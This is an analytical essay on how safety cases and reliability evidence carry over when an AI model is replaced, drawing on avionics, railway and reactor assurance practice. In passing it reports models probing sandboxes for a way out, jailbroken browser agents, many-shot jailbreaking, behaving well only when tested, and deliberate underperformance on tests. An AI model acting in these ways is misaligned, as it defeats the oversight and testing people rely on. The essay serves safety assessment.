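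An assessor can confirm that W is identical in the new system, and removing the adapter restores the approved model exactly. So the original approval still holds when the model is used without the adapter. It doesn't cover the two together, because the adapter changes the inputs to every later layer. Those layers keep the same parameters, but like Ariane's reference system, they now operate on inputs that differ from before. Even a small adapter can have large effects. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) made a model broadly misaligned with a single adapter in which B had one column and A had one row.

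Filters that block dangerous requests or answers are better candidates because they are separate programs, so the developer can replace the model without altering them. The developer could claim full credit for a filter's code but only partial credit for its accuracy. If testers had measured how well the filter recognised dangerous answers from the old model, they would have to repeat the test on the successor's answers, which may use different wording or put the same information into computer code. A filter that reads only users' requests is less affected by this, though people may also ask a more capable model for different things.

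Access limits, such as denying the model an internet connection or a password, are the closest thing to partitioning in an AI system. They are conventional software, so engineers can trace and test them in the usual ways. However, avionics partitions mainly have to contain faults, while access limits may also have to contain a model that looks for a way out, as Anthropic's sandbox tests showed some models do. Evidence that a sandbox held an older model is therefore weak evidence that the same sandbox will hold a more capable one. Evidence that a computer has no network connection at all carries over much better to a new model.

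The training pipeline, meaning the programs that collect the data and train the model, may also be the same for both versions. A developer could reasonably reuse evidence that these programs remove duplicate texts or label harmful ones correctly. The pipeline resembles a compiler, but an unchanged compiler should produce the same program from the same source code, whereas training the same design of network on the same data can produce a model with hundreds of different failures in every 10,000 cases, as Yan and colleagues found with image classifiers. A developer therefore can't use the fact that the pipeline is unchanged as evidence of how the new model behaves.

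The developer can also reuse the tests but not their results, so it has to run them again on the new model. This is like the partial credit in the table above, where the integrator gets the tests ready-made but has to run them on its own processor. The developer also has to check that each test still works. For instance, if the new model's training data included the questions, a good score may only show that the model has memorised the answers.

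### Why there are no partitions inside the network

All the layers of a typical language model read from and add to the same list of numbers for each word. No operating system reserves parts of that list for particular subjects, such as chemistry or cookery. Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks can store more concepts than they have neurons by giving the concepts overlapping patterns.

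A small example shows how this affects a safety claim. A layer with two numbers can represent three concepts by spacing their patterns evenly around a circle, 120 degrees apart. Suppose the pattern for cookery is (1, 0) and the pattern for danger is (−0.5, 0.87). A later neuron detects danger by multiplying the layer's two numbers by the corresponding numbers in the danger pattern and adding the results. If each concept present has strength 1, a text about cookery alone gives −0.5, danger alone gives 1, and a request that contains both gives 0.5. The neuron responds to the combined request because 0.5 is positive.

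Suppose fine-tuning on recipes raises the strength of cookery to 3. The same dangerous request now gives −1.5 + 1 = −0.5, and the neuron no longer responds, even though the developer has not changed the danger pattern or the neuron that detects it. In Krodel and Romanski's terms this is unintended coupling, and no partition exists to prevent it. Real networks have many more numbers and usually much less overlap between any two concepts, so one change would normally have a smaller effect, but they also have far more concepts that can interfere with one another.

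The lack of partitions also means that a developer can't simply switch off what a product doesn't need. For example, a chatbot that answers questions about train times may run on a model that can also explain how to attack a computer network. The FAA expects companies that reuse a component to deal with its unused functions, and the Ariane inquiry recommended switching off unneeded functions in flight.

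Some researchers are trying to build partitions into models during training. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues choose which parameters each training example can change. They trained a small network to compress and reconstruct images of handwritten digits, making the digits 0 to 4 use one half of its internal code and 5 to 9 the other half. They then trained a separate network to reconstruct the digits from the second half alone. It could reconstruct only 5 to 9, so the information had been separated.

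In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) applied a version of this to a small language model trained on English Wikipedia. Biology articles could change only a reserved set of parameters, which the researchers deleted after training. When some articles had the wrong labels, this removed the model's biology knowledge with less damage to its other knowledge than leaving the biology articles out of the training data. Restoring the biology knowledge through further training also took seven times as many steps as it did after RMU, a method that removes knowledge from a finished model.

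A third approach trains separate parts of a larger model on separate data. In *FlexOlmo* (2025), Shi, Bhagia and colleagues let each data owner train its own module alongside a fixed public model. Users can include or leave out a module without any retraining. The largest combined model had 37 billion parameters, which makes it much smaller than the leading commercial models but far larger than the models in the other two experiments.

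These methods could let a developer reuse part of an earlier approval. Suppose it keeps the model's knowledge of biology in a removable module and freezes everything else. It can then retrain the module for approved laboratories while the public version, which lacks the module, stays identical and keeps its approval. The laboratories' version needs a new assessment of all its behaviour, because the module adds its results to the same numbers as the rest of the model. These methods therefore support a claim about what happens when a part is absent, but they don't provide composability, which would mean that adding or changing the part leaves the rest of the model's behaviour as it was.

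### New tools and longer runs

A developer can also change what a model is allowed to do without changing its parameters. Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, gave existing models control of a web browser. Models that refused harmful instructions as chatbots often carried them out as browser agents. When people reworded the instructions to get around refusals, agents based on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks, and agents based on another OpenAI model, o1-preview, attempted 63. Rewording also works against chatbots, so browser access doesn't explain all of this, but the models' refusals in conversation were clearly not enough to justify approving the agents.

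The length of the input is another condition. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues filled prompts with invented conversations in which an assistant answered harmful questions, then added a harmful question for the model to answer. Five such conversations did not get harmful answers from Claude 2.0, but 256 consistently did. Prompts that long became possible only when developers raised the limit on how much text a model can read at once. A developer that tested a model with short inputs, raised the limit and reused the old results would repeat Ariane's mistake, because the old tests would not have covered the lengths at which the failure occurs.

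Longer autonomous runs increase the risk even if the model behaves the same way at every step. If it goes beyond its instructions in one action out of 10,000, the chance that this happens at least once is about 0.2% in a session of 20 actions and about 18% in a run of 2,000. The actions are treated as independent here, but they aren't, because the model reads the record of what it has already done. It may correct an early mistake or build on it, and tests of short sessions can't show which.

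A developer could partly address this by specifying a usage domain for each model: the tools it may use, the longest input, the longest run without human review, and the number of copies that may work together. Ordinary software can enforce these limits while the developer controls access to the model, but not once people have downloaded the parameters. The limits also don't restrict what users ask. EASA's definition requires a complete list of conditions, and nobody can write one for a model that accepts any text.

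## Safety arguments that can be revised in part

A company that reuses old test results still has to revise the argument that connects them to its conclusion. In *Misuse of safety cases*, Weits and Stanghellini (2019) complain that in railway signalling, any change to an approved baseline invalidates its safety case unless the company restarts the assessment. The case is usually a Word document full of references to other documents, so it is hard to tell which paragraphs a new signal controller affects. Engineers have therefore looked for ways to write safety cases that let them revise only the parts a change affects.

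### How a change spreads through an argument

Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, start by drawing the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The main claim, for example that a control system is safe, goes at the top. A strategy explains how smaller claims add up to it, perhaps with one claim for each hazard. Every branch should end in evidence, such as a test report. Beside the claims, engineers record the context and assumptions behind them, such as an aircraft's operating limits.

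Their main example is a computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor. In simplified form, part of the argument is:

- **Claim:** the computer responds in less than 5 seconds.
  - **Claim:** the longest possible response takes 2.7 seconds. *Evidence:* an analysis of the code. *Assumption:* the engineers have the right figure for how long the processor takes over each instruction.
  - **Claim:** the longest response anyone has measured took 2.4 seconds. *Evidence:* timing tests.

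If someone finds a flaw in the software tool that analysed the code, the engineers begin what Kelly and McDermid call the damage phase. They recognise the problem, mark the element of the diagram it challenges, and follow the links to see what else is in doubt. Here they mark the code analysis, then the 2.7-second claim, then possibly the 5-second claim. They can stop there because the timing tests support the 5-second claim separately, with 2.6 seconds to spare.

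In the recovery phase, the engineers choose a repair and rebuild the argument from the highest damaged claim downwards. They could accept the weaker argument for a while, but rerunning the analysis with a corrected tool is probably best. If the new answer is 2.9 seconds, they rewrite that claim and leave the one above it unchanged. They also have to check whether the repair damages anything else and, if it does, repeat the procedure.

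A challenge to a piece of evidence mostly affects the claims above it that rely on it. A change in context affects more of the argument, because every claim below the one it is attached to inherits that context. If an aircraft starts flying outside its old operating limits, every claim that assumed those limits is in doubt, however good the test reports are.

Kelly and McDermid recommend two ways of containing damage. One is to leave a safety margin, a "crumple zone" that absorbs a bad result before it reaches the claims above. The other is to support important claims with different kinds of evidence, which works only if the evidence is independent. If the reactor's engineers had used the faulty analysis to choose which responses to time, the flaw could have weakened both branches.

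The procedure can't start until someone notices the challenge, which can be hard even when nobody has modified the system. British trains have a buzzer that warns the driver of a signal. If it sounds more often than necessary, drivers may learn to cancel it automatically. A safety case that assumes they will react to it is then wrong, even though the train hasn't changed.

The rules for following links deliberately mark everything a change might affect, and an engineer then decides which marks to ignore. Kelly and McDermid suggest writing down the reasons for each "no impact" decision so that others can check it. A review of the research, *Safety Case Maintenance*, found that existing methods flag more of the case than a change affects, and that companies still do this work by hand, which is expensive and leads to errors. The diagram also leaves out some dependencies. For example, GSN does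 not normally show links between pieces of evidence, such as a system's failure rate and the component analysis used to calculate it.

### Modules and contracts

A company can further limit how much a change affects the safety case by dividing the case into modules. The Industrial Avionics Working Group, a consortium that includes BAE Systems and General Dynamics, tried this with money from the UK Ministry of Defence. Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues (2007), in *The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification*, explain that for all but the most trivial changes, the cost of recertifying a system depended on the size of the system, and often approached or exceeded the cost of the original certification. The group wanted the cost to depend on the size of the change instead.

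A modular safety case was written for the software in a military aircraft's mission computer, alongside the conventional case on which the project relied. In this method, engineers first list likely changes, such as new customer requirements or hardware that goes out of production. They then draw the module boundaries so that each change stays inside one module if possible.

For each piece of software, engineers record what it guarantees and what it needs from the rest of the system. Suppose the navigation software guarantees an accurate position as long as it receives satellite data, and the weapons software needs an accurate position. If the company rewrites the navigation software and can show that the guarantee still holds under the same condition, the argument about the weapons software can stay as it is. If the new version also needs radar data, the engineers only have to check whether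 the rest of the system supplies it.

The modules also need to refer to one another, but if one module names a particular claim in another, rewriting the second forces an edit to the first. To avoid this, both can refer to a safety case contract, a separate record of which claim supports which. *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts*, by Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, reports that the group first tried to write its contracts as tables, following an earlier proposal by Kelly, but switched to small GSN diagrams because a table had no room for the reasoning that connects the claims.

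In their example, one module needs assurance that applications sharing a computer cannot interfere with one another, and another module contains the claim that partitioning prevents this. A note lower down in the second module limits the claim to two partitions, *p* and *q*. If the contract matched only the main claims, it would cover applications in every partition. The engineers therefore have to search the supporting module's reasoning for limits and copy them into the contract.

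A company that builds a product on somebody else's language model could easily rely on a safety claim in conditions that the evidence doesn't cover. For example, the developer might claim that its model refuses dangerous requests, with evidence from short conversations in English, and the company might rely on that claim for long conversations in Hindi. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes separate but connected arguments for a general-purpose model and for the system that contains it. If the company wrote down exactly what its product needs from the model, it would know what to test when the developer replaces the model.

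But the developer can't divide up the model itself in this way. The avionics group asks whether engineers can argue that the modules don't interfere with one another, and nobody can currently argue that for a network's abilities in chemistry and cooking. The most likely change, further training, alters the whole network, so the model has to be a single module. The group's experience was also limited. In 2007 it had only tried writing a modular case, and its process for revising one was still immature.

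### Recording how far a number may move

Jaradat, Graydon and Bate, in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, suggest labelling each piece of evidence with its own version and the versions of everything used to produce it. In their example, engineers have analysed version 1.0 of the design of a vehicle's fuel-level monitor, and version 1.1 then merges two of the program's tasks. A tool could compare the labels and flag the analysis as out of date, much as programmers' tools work out which files to recompile. The researchers had not built such a tool, but AI developers could adopt the labels with little effort by recording the checkpoint, standing instructions, tools and grading model version for each test result.

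The labels show only that evidence is old, and old evidence may still be good enough. In *Using Sensitivity Analysis to Facilitate The Maintenance of Safety Cases*, Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat calculate how much worse each component could get before a claim fails. In their example, an imaginary aircraft's braking computer must lose braking commands on fewer than 33 flights in a million. The estimated rate is 1.5 in a million, which leaves a margin of 31.5 in a million.

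| Fault | Current estimate, per million flights | Highest tolerable figure if nothing else changes |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor wrongly reports a failure | 0.8 | 32.3 |
| The switch between channels sticks halfway | 0.65 | 32.2 |
| The electronics fail in one of the two channels | 150 | about 145,000 |

Either of the top two faults alone disables braking commands, so each can increase by at most the spare 31.5. An electronics failure usually does no harm because the other channel takes over, so the claim would still hold even if one channel failed on about 14% of flights.

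The researchers put each limit into a contract attached to the safety case. If a supplier changes the monitor and its fault rate rises to 5 in a million, the engineers update the figure and do no further work on the argument. The contract also states that no other fault rate has risen, that the failures are independent and that the logic of the calculation is unchanged. The first condition is needed because the fault rates of the monitor and the switch could each rise to 20 in a million and stay within their limits, but their total would exceed 33 in a million.

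The method needs a believable probability for every fault, which developers of language models rarely have. It also assumes that faults are independent, which is doubtful for these models. If a developer used one model to monitor another and both came from the same starting model, they might fail on the same requests. The chance of both failing would then be much higher than the product of their failure rates.

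### Arguing only about the difference

For the imaginary flight computer, a delta safety case would cover the new altitude routine, its effects on the autopilot and the altitude alert, and the reasons for leaving the radio tuning alone. It would refer to the approved case for everything else. Regulators have procedures for such documents. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Assessment of Change Safety Cases* (2019) describes in 208 pages how an authority should assess the safety case for a change to a system that provides an operational service.

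The standard objection is that nobody rereads the baseline's safety case. The delta case may contain a hundred pages about the altitude routine and one sentence stating that the regulator approved the rest. Its author has a deadline and the reviewer's job is to assess the change, so a mistake in the original case can go unnoticed through any number of careful reviews. The mistake also becomes harder to question as more approvals rely on it.

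Rereading may not be enough either. The Nimrod's safety case was a new document about the whole aircraft, which took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. According to the official review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* explains that design flaws introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989 all contributed to the loss of the aircraft. The team had the chance to find all three, but it had started by assuming that the aircraft was safe.

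A good compromise is for the reviewer of a delta case to reread the parts of the old case on which the new one relies most and look for evidence that they are wrong, since a full review for every change would defeat the purpose of a delta case. A reviewer of the 737 MAX would then have had a reason to reopen the old analysis of the angle-of-attack sensors. This is possible only if the baseline has a safety case. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer may compare its new model with one released before July 2025 that nobody had assessed under the Code, so there may be no safety case to reread.

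### Safety cases that update continuously

Delta cases assume that changes arrive one at a time and that somebody announces them. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes safety cases that can be revised whenever new information arrives, including after release, an idea borrowed from self-driving cars. Developers attach measurable indicators to the claims, and software flags a claim when its indicator crosses a limit, so that people can revise the affected part. The paper demonstrates this with a template for arguing that a model cannot help much with cyberattacks. The original argument still has to be right, as the paper acknowledges, because an indicator can't warn of a danger that nobody thought to measure.

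Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, goes further by automating much of the revision. Each piece of evidence is a record containing the property tested, the measure, the result, the conditions and a digital fingerprint of the exact file tested. The records form a graph. For example, a claim that a chatbot is truthful might depend on records of how accurate its documents are and how well it finds the right ones. When a developer changes a file, the software rechecks only the records that depend on it and loads the rest from storage.

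Zhao works through the example of a chatbot that looks up answers in a collection of documents. The original 8,000 documents are 95% accurate, and the developer adds 2,000 that are 80% accurate. The software calculates the accuracy of the new collection without anyone checking it again:

(8,000 × 0.95 + 2,000 × 0.80) / 10,000 = 0.92

After release, a monitor checks a sample of the chatbot's answers. Errors rise from 2% to 5%. The system alerts the engineers because the rate is above the 3% limit in the developer's policy, and restores the previous version because the rate is also above 4%.

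Automatically returning to a known version would be valuable in a case like that of the flattering GPT-4o, if somebody had set up a measure of flattery. The calculation is less useful for language models, because it works only when the properties of the parts determine that of the whole. The average accuracy across two sets of documents can be calculated from the accuracy for each set, but no such formula gives a model's refusal rate after further training, so the developer has to measure it. Zhao makes a similar point about privacy. A developer can certify that a data set contains no personal information, but after training it has to test whether the model reveals what it memorised.

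Rechecking only what depends on a change also saves little work when the change is to the model, because nearly every safety claim depends on the model. The software can also follow only the dependencies that people have recorded. One of the 2,000 new documents might contain hidden instructions that make the chatbot misbehave, but Zhao's example doesn't link the record of the model's resistance to manipulation to the documents, so the software wouldn't flag that record for rechecking. Zhao acknowledges that the method suits numerical evidence, and proposes that experts sign off on judgments that can't be put into numbers.

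### An objection from safety engineers

Some safety engineers think AI researchers use the term "safety case" without following enough of the practice behind it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that the safety cases proposed for advanced models mostly justify a release after the developer has built the model. In other industries, engineers start the case when development begins and maintain it until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions its designers made throughout development, not because the test aircraft didn't crash.

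This criticism matters for successor models. If model A's safety case consists of test results from the week before release, almost none of it carries over to model B, because the tests were run on A. If the case also covers how the developer screened the training data and checked the scoring of the model's attempts in reinforcement learning, B's developer can reuse the parts that cover unchanged steps. The developer still has to test B, but starts with reasons to expect a particular result.

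Feakins and colleagues also object to how some of these arguments are drawn. In one proposed case, the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no reasoning in between. This makes the case hard to revise. If a later model scores worse on one of the tests, the diagram doesn't show why the test mattered or whether another result could make up for it.

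The argument against dividing up the safety case is less convincing. The concern is that a separate case for pretraining would hide how the stages of development affect one another, but the avionics group divides its cases and records such effects in contracts. The main difficulty for AI is that nobody knows all the effects that should go into the contract.

AISI's researchers would probably accept part of this criticism. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues suggest in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that an engineering team could keep updating a safety case throughout development and consult it when deciding whether to fine-tune a model. They also list open questions, such as how far to trust tests of what a model can do and whether future models might deliberately do badly on them.

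### Predecessors in published risk reports

Anthropic has sometimes relied on comparison with an earlier model, as when it decided that Claude Opus 4.1 needed no new full assessment. Its reports on sabotage by its own models show how such a judgment can change. A pilot report in October 2025 put the risk from Opus 4 at very low but not completely negligible, and the February 2026 report on Opus 4.6 used almost the same words. In April 2026, Anthropic described the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for previous models. Without a number, readers can't tell how far the risk has risen, or how much further it could rise and still be "very low".

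Anthropic also considered Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, but thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true because people give a more capable model harder work and more freedom, and its rare mistakes can do more damage. In GSN terms, the evidence about the model's behaviour improved while the context got worse, so comparing behaviour alone would not have shown the added risk.

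### From model A to model B

Suppose a developer offers model A to the public as a chatbot, and argues in a safety case that A does not make serious cyberattacks much more likely. The developer then makes model B by giving A more reinforcement learning on long programming tasks, and lets B browse the web and run code. The table marks a claim as kept if A's evidence still supports it, as rechecked if it may well be true but needs new evidence, and as void if the change has removed the reason for believing it.

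| Claim in A's safety case | Evidence for A | For B | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Outsiders cannot copy the parameters | Security audit | Kept | The storage is the same, though engineers must confirm that B's tools cannot reach it |
| 2. The pretraining data contained no working attack code | Records of data screening | Kept, but of little use | B had the same pretraining, but can now find attack code on the web |
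| 3. The model refuses 98% of requests for help with attacks | Refusal tests in conversation | Rechecked | Training changed the parameters, and models that refuse in conversation may not refuse when using tools |
| 4. A filter stops 99% of the dangerous requests it receives | Tests of the filter | Rechecked | The filter is the same, but users may split an attack into harmless-looking tasks |
| 5. The model does not work against its users or developer | Audit of its behaviour | Rechecked | Reinforcement learning can create bad tendencies; model diffing may suggest where to look |
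| 6. Staff can stop misuse within a day | Practice exercises | Rechecked | An attack that B runs itself may finish in an hour |
| 7. A person has to carry out whatever the model suggests | Description of the product | Void | B can run code |
| 8. The model cannot complete an attack on a company's network | 50 simulated attacks, none completed | Void | The developer trained B to finish long tasks and gave it the tools |

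Engineers have to examine the links as well as the claims. For example, Claim 2 is still true but no longer supports the conclusion that the model lacks the knowledge for an attack. Claim 7 is part of the context and no longer holds, so there is also doubt about the tests for the other claims, which the developer ran on a model that could only chat.

Claim 8 is a claim that A is unable to do something, and it lapses for a different reason from the claims marked for rechecking. The developer hopes that B refuses dangerous requests about as often as A did, so it can test whether B is no worse. But it deliberately trained B to be better at the kind of work covered by claim 8, so A's failures are no evidence that B will fail. The developer can repeat the 50 simulations with B and make a new claim if B fails them all.

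A small improvement can make B dangerous. Suppose an attack has ten independent steps, and A gets each one right 60% of the time. A then completes the whole attack with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, and has a 74% chance of failing all 50 simulations. If B gets each step right 90% of the time, it succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and would complete about 17 of the 50. Raising reliability on each step by half makes a complete attack about 58 times as likely.

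The loss of claim 8 also changes what the developer needs from claim 4. Suppose users make 10,000 serious requests for help with an attack each year, and leave aside the model's own refusals. The filter misses 1%, so 100 get through. These lead to an average of 0.6 completed attacks a year with A and about 35 with B. To bring B down to A's level, the filter could miss only about one request in 5,800. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 17,000 dangerous test requests with no misses. Getting 99% again on the old filter tests would keep the claim true as written, but it would not be enough.

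Kelly and McDermid list three ways to recover a damaged argument: weaken the requirement, restrict the context or find more evidence. The developer could restrict the context by taking away B's ability to run code. That would restore claim 7 but not claim 8, because a user could still run B's commands by hand.

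## How far the old system's record supports the new one

In the comparison of models A and B, the developer had to collect most of A's evidence again, but it may still have A's record in service, which a few weeks of testing can't replace. If A has answered millions of requests with hardly any serious failures, and B is probably an improvement, it seems wasteful to ignore that record when assessing B. Statisticians who study safety software have calculated that such a record can replace many tests when the new system has had very few, but that its value falls quickly as the new system's own tests accumulate.

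### The worst case before testing

The calculation concerns the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a system fails on a randomly chosen real demand. For reactor shutdown software, a demand is an emergency in which it has to act. For a language model, a demand is a user's request, and a failure might be a dangerous answer.

Nobody knows this probability exactly. In Bayesian inference, an assessor describes the uncertainty with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values, and updates it as test results arrive. Few assessors can defend a whole distribution. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only a few beliefs that the assessor can defend. The result is the most pessimistic one that any prior consistent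 with those beliefs would give.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, applied this to a new system B that replaces an old system A and does the same job. The assessor supplies three numbers:

- *p*, a bound on A's probability of failure;
- α, the chance that A is worse than this bound;
- *c*, the confidence that B fails no more often than A.

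The last of these expresses a no-worse claim as a number. Similar claims are common in regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration asks whether a new medical device is "substantially equivalent" to one on the market, and French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe overall as the old one. But Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case where anyone had given *c* a numerical value.

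In one of their examples, *p* is 0.001, α is 0.01 and *c* is 0.9. The assessor is therefore 99% sure that A fails on at most one demand in 1,000, and 90% sure that B is no worse. There is a 1% chance of being wrong about A and a 10% chance of being wrong about B. In the worst case these never coincide, so there is an 11% chance that one of the beliefs is false. In the other 89%, B is no worse than A and A meets its bound, so B fails on at most one demand in 1,000. The assessor has claimed nothing about B in the remaining 11%, so the worst case there is that B fails every time. B's expected probability of failure is then

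0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1 ≈ 0.111

In general, if *c* is greater than α, the worst case is

(*c* − α)*p* + 1 − (*c* − α) = 1 − (*c* − α)(1 − *p*)

If *c* is no greater than α, the worst case is 1, and A's record gives B no support. In this example, an assessor who is certain that B is no worse than A still gets 0.011, because of the 1% doubt about A.

### What testing B adds

These figures are pessimistic, but they improve quickly once B passes some tests, because a system that fails every time cannot pass even one. After 1,000 failure-free tests, the worst case for the doubtful 11% is a failure probability of about 0.002, which is high enough to matter but low enough to give B a fair chance of passing. A system with that failure probability passes all 1,000 tests about 13% of the time, compared with 37% for one that fails on average once in 1,000 tests. The successful tests therefore reduce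 the doubtful 11% to about 4%, and the expected probability of failure falls to 0.00104.

The table shows the worst-case expected probability of failure for several values of *c*, with *p* and α as before.

| Confidence that B is no worse | No tests | 10 failure-free tests | 1,000 failure-free tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.00135 | 0.00100 |
| 0.99 | 0.021 | 0.00171 | 0.00101 |
| 0.9 | 0.111 | 0.00513 | 0.00104 |
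| 0.55 | 0.461 | 0.024 | 0.00124 |

The assessor's opinion of the change, *c*, hardly affects the result after 1,000 tests, but after ten tests the result for a *c* of 0.55 is nearly five times as bad as for 0.9.

An assessor who ignored A and started by treating every failure probability as equally likely would expect B to fail with probability 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* failure-free tests. That is 0.083 after ten tests and 0.00100 after 1,000. So A's record makes a large difference after ten tests but a negligible one after 1,000. A developer that can run a thousand automated tests should probably run them. The record is more useful for tests that need weeks of expert time, but the estimate then depends heavily on *c*.

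### A limit that testing cannot pass

Even ten million tests would not bring the bound below 0.001. The assessor has said only that A is probably no worse than *p* and that B is probably no worse than A. Both statements would be true if each system had exactly a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each demand. The worst-case prior therefore gives no weight to any lower failure probability, and no number of successful tests can add weight where the prior has none.

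This changes if the assessor can defend some chance that A is perfect, meaning that it will not fail on any demand. If that chance is 50% and *c* is 0.9, there is at least a 40% chance that both systems are perfect, and each test that B passes makes this more likely. After B passes 10,000 tests, the worst-case expected probability of failure is 0.000037 and still falling. If the assessor can justify a full probability distribution for A, the limit is also lower, though not necessarily zero.

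Engineers can sometimes argue that a simple program, such as one that shuts down a reactor when the temperature passes a threshold, is free of faults. Nobody could seriously argue this about a large language model's answers, but engineers might argue it about the ordinary software around the model, such as a rule that blocks all network connections.

### Why the old record makes a bad prior

Suppose an assessor is certain that the new system, B, is no worse than the old one, A. Littlewood and colleagues proved that it is too optimistic to use everything the assessor believes about A's failure probability as the prior for B and then update it with B's tests, even though this seems cautious.

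For example, an assessor might be 90% sure that A fails once in 10,000 demands, but think there is a 10% chance that it fails once in ten. B then passes 100 tests. If the assessor uses the same beliefs as the prior for B, the bad possibility almost disappears, because a system that fails once in ten has about one chance in 38,000 of passing all 100 tests. B's expected probability of failure drops to 0.0001.

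But B may be better than A, which would make its remaining faults harder to find. If A fails once in ten, perhaps B fails once in 100. B would then pass all 100 tests 37% of the time, so the tests are much weaker evidence against this possibility. The expected probability of failure is about 0.0005, or five times as high.

The gap between the two answers can grow as tests accumulate. In one of the paper's examples, the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A and expects A to fail about once in 1,000 demands. After 100,000 failure-free tests, using A's distribution as the prior for B gives an expected failure rate of 0.0000089, while the true worst case is 0.0000263. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes a related problem. The prior that gives the worst answer to one question, such as the expected failure rate, can give an optimistic answer to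 another, such as how confident to be that the rate is below a bound.

### "Proven in use"

Companies often argue that a component is safe because it has worked for years elsewhere. IEC 61508, a general standard for the safety of electronic systems, accepts such proven-in-use arguments only for an identical system in identical conditions. Electronic Design's *Testing Maps The Road To Confidence-From-Use* illustrates why with a case described by Peter Ladkin, in which engineers moved the software for a temperature sensor to a new processor that was guaranteed to run the same instructions. But the new sensor was more sensitive, so it interrupted the program more often and overwhelmed it.

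Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, consider the standard too strict. They argue that small changes can drastically reduce reliability but rarely do, so the old system's record should still count, though for less. They extended the 2020 method to calculate how confident an assessor can be that the new system, B, meets a bound, given how many demands B and the old system, A, have each handled without failure. The same mathematics applies to one system used in two environments.

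A longer record for A can make B harder to approve. In calculations using figures for a self-driving car, the aim is 95% confidence that B will have no more than one fatal event per 100 million miles. An assessor who considered B alone would need 75.5 million fatality-free miles. When A's record is short, the new method requires more than that, because it allows for the possibility that B is very good only if A is very bad. B needs fewer miles as A's record grows to around 500 million miles. Beyond that point B needs more, and eventually no practical number of miles is enough.

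The reason is that the assessor has not ruled out the possibility that, if A is extremely good, B is just bad enough to miss the target. The longer A goes without a failure, the more likely it is that A is extremely good, and the more weight this possibility gets. Salako and colleagues expect readers to find it absurd, and advise them to look for evidence that rules it out. That should usually be possible with conventional software. It is harder with neural networks, since *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that better-aligned models tended to deteriorate more under narrow training. This finding falls well short of showing that good models have bad successors, but it means an assessor could not assume the opposite.

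*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much an old record counts after a milder change, in which the same car drives in the same city in summer instead of winter. Adverse conditions make up 14% of the winter scenarios and 9% of the summer ones, which the paper takes as grounds for 90% confidence that summer is no worse. In its example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count as much as about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. The paper leaves changes to the system itself for future work.

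### When tests depend on one another

All these calculations assume that tests are independent, so that one result gives no information about the next once the failure probability is known. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, worked out what happens when an assessor has some doubt about this. They model dependence by the probability that a failure is followed by another. At the extreme, every test has the same outcome, so a system that fails on one demand in 10,000 would pass all its tests with probability 0.9999, whether there were ten or ten million.

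With a 5% chance of such positive dependence, the assessor's worst-case confidence rises at first as B passes more tests, then peaks and falls towards zero. Even if B really fails only once in 20,000 demands, it has just a 0.7% chance of passing 100,000 independent tests. But a worse system will almost certainly pass them if the tests are too easy or the checker cannot recognise a failure, so these become more likely explanations as the successes continue.

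Systems that might be perfect are again an exception, because a perfect system is certain to pass. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that failure-free tests cannot undermine confidence in such systems.

Test results are positively dependent when a language model recognises tests and behaves well in them, because it would pass a million tests of the same kind as easily as a thousand. More ordinary forms of dependence are also common. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, derives all its cases from 76 tasks, so its margins of error come from resampling whole tasks rather than individual cases.

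### The assumptions applied to language models

Some engineers reject this kind of statistics altogether. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* argues that software defects differ from random hardware failures, and that the usual methods make unwarranted assumptions and produce overly optimistic failure rates. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports that the drafters of the aviation software standard also decided against numerical requirements in the early 1990s, because they did not trust the available methods. The usual reply is that the faults may not change, but the demands arrive unpredictably, so it makes sense to speak of the probability of meeting a fault. This is a good reply for a reactor, but whether it holds for a language model depends on where the requests come from.

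The tests have to resemble real demands. This is easier for AI developers than for reactor engineers, because a popular AI service receives more requests in a day than a reactor's shutdown system does in its lifetime. Where its privacy rules allow, a developer could give B a random sample of the requests A received. Conversations are harder to reuse than single questions, because each message a user typed after the first depended on A's replies.

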